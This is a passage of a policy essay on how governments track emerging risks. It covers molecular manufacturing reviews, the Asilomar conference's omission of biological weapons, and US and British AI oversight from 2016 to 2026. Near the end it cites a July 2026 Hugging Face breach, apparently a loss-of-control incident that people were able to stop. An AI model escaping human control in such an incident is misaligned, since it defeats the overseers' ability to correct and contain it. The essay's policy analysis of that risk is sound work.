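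Congress removed the feasibility study of molecular manufacturing in 2003 before any official body had examined the subject, which fails the test. The later review did much better. Its chapter on the question, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), reported that most scientists in the field thought it too early to predict what such machines could do. The committee recommended defining the basic experimental steps most important to the long-term goal, along with smaller studies to prove the principles. This was very close to a list of review triggers, but no agency was responsible for writing the list or responding when somebody completed a step.

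Some of those steps have now happened. In May 2026, Cowie and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the same company, then reported adding carbon to a clean silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it. Removal matters because a machine that builds complicated objects would probably need to clear sites as well as fill them. The committee found the subject hard to judge mainly because experiments like these were lacking, so its judgement deserves a review. The review can be short, since the experiments are still extremely far from a factory.

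No harm appears to have been done so far, and the history could reasonably be called a success. Officials waited for experiments, the experiments came first, and a review in 2027 would still be decades early. But officials are in this position partly because a company chose to publish. A secret military laboratory would not have published, and no official had the job of looking for one.

**Weapons at Asilomar.** The Asilomar organisers had three and a half days to reach an agreement on laboratory safety, so it made sense to limit the agenda. Weak evidence was not why they left out biological weapons, since some of them already suspected a Soviet programme. They left the subject to a treaty that had no inspectors, and nobody made sure that the diplomats had biologists to advise them. The safety guidelines kept American academics from doing some dangerous experiments but did not apply to foreign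 armies.

Governments deserve more blame than the scientists. They had intelligence services, had negotiated the treaty, and could have set up a standing group of biologists for very little money.

In the organisers' defence, a long argument about weapons might have wrecked the agreement on safety, and the Soviet programme would have gone ahead anyway. If famous biologists had publicly declared the new technique ideal for weapons, they might even have helped Soviet officials ask for a larger budget. These points largely excuse the conference, but they don't explain why nobody took up the question afterwards, in private if necessary.

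**AI before 2023.** President Obama's advisers gave long-term risks little weight in current policy, which was defensible given the AI systems of 2016. Unlike the British nanotechnology group, they also recommended that a government subcommittee track AI's progress towards a list of milestones, update the list and report regularly to senior officials. A new administration took office three months later, and any reports the subcommittee produced had no visible effect on policy.

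Governments were therefore poorly prepared when ChatGPT appeared. Britain and the United States had to create institutes to test advanced models, and officials who had worked on bias and privacy could offer only limited help. Hiring a few dozen specialists in 2018 would have cost much less.

The strongest reply is that the delay did little harm, since governments reacted within months in 2023 and no catastrophe had happened. Specialists hired in 2018 might have spent five years studying systems that soon became obsolete, but they would also have learned how fast the field was changing, and that knowledge would have stayed useful.

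In 2025, the American government turned its AI policy towards economic competition without any finding that the extreme scenarios had become less likely. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published less than two weeks before the Paris summit, had recorded wide disagreement among experts about loss of control. Officials had also cut protections against present harms, so those protections could do little to make up for the reduced attention to extreme scenarios.

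Governments kept up more monitoring than the speeches suggested. The American and British institutes went on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the European duties for the most capable models took effect that August. California's new law required the state to review its definitions every year from 2027, much as Congress had set review dates for air pollution. But American federal officials monitored the risk of losing control of AI much less, because they had told their institute to concentrate on demonstrable risks.

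The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 can't by itself prove that officials were wrong in 2025, since Yoshua Bengio and colleagues still thought in February 2026 that current systems were too weak to pose a risk of loss of control. But officials had not said beforehand what kind of demonstration would count or what they would do about it. This weakens the argument that the American approach worked because officials waited for a demonstration, got one that people were able to stop, and then paid more attention. Their main response after the breach was a voluntary agreement that at first had no deadlines.
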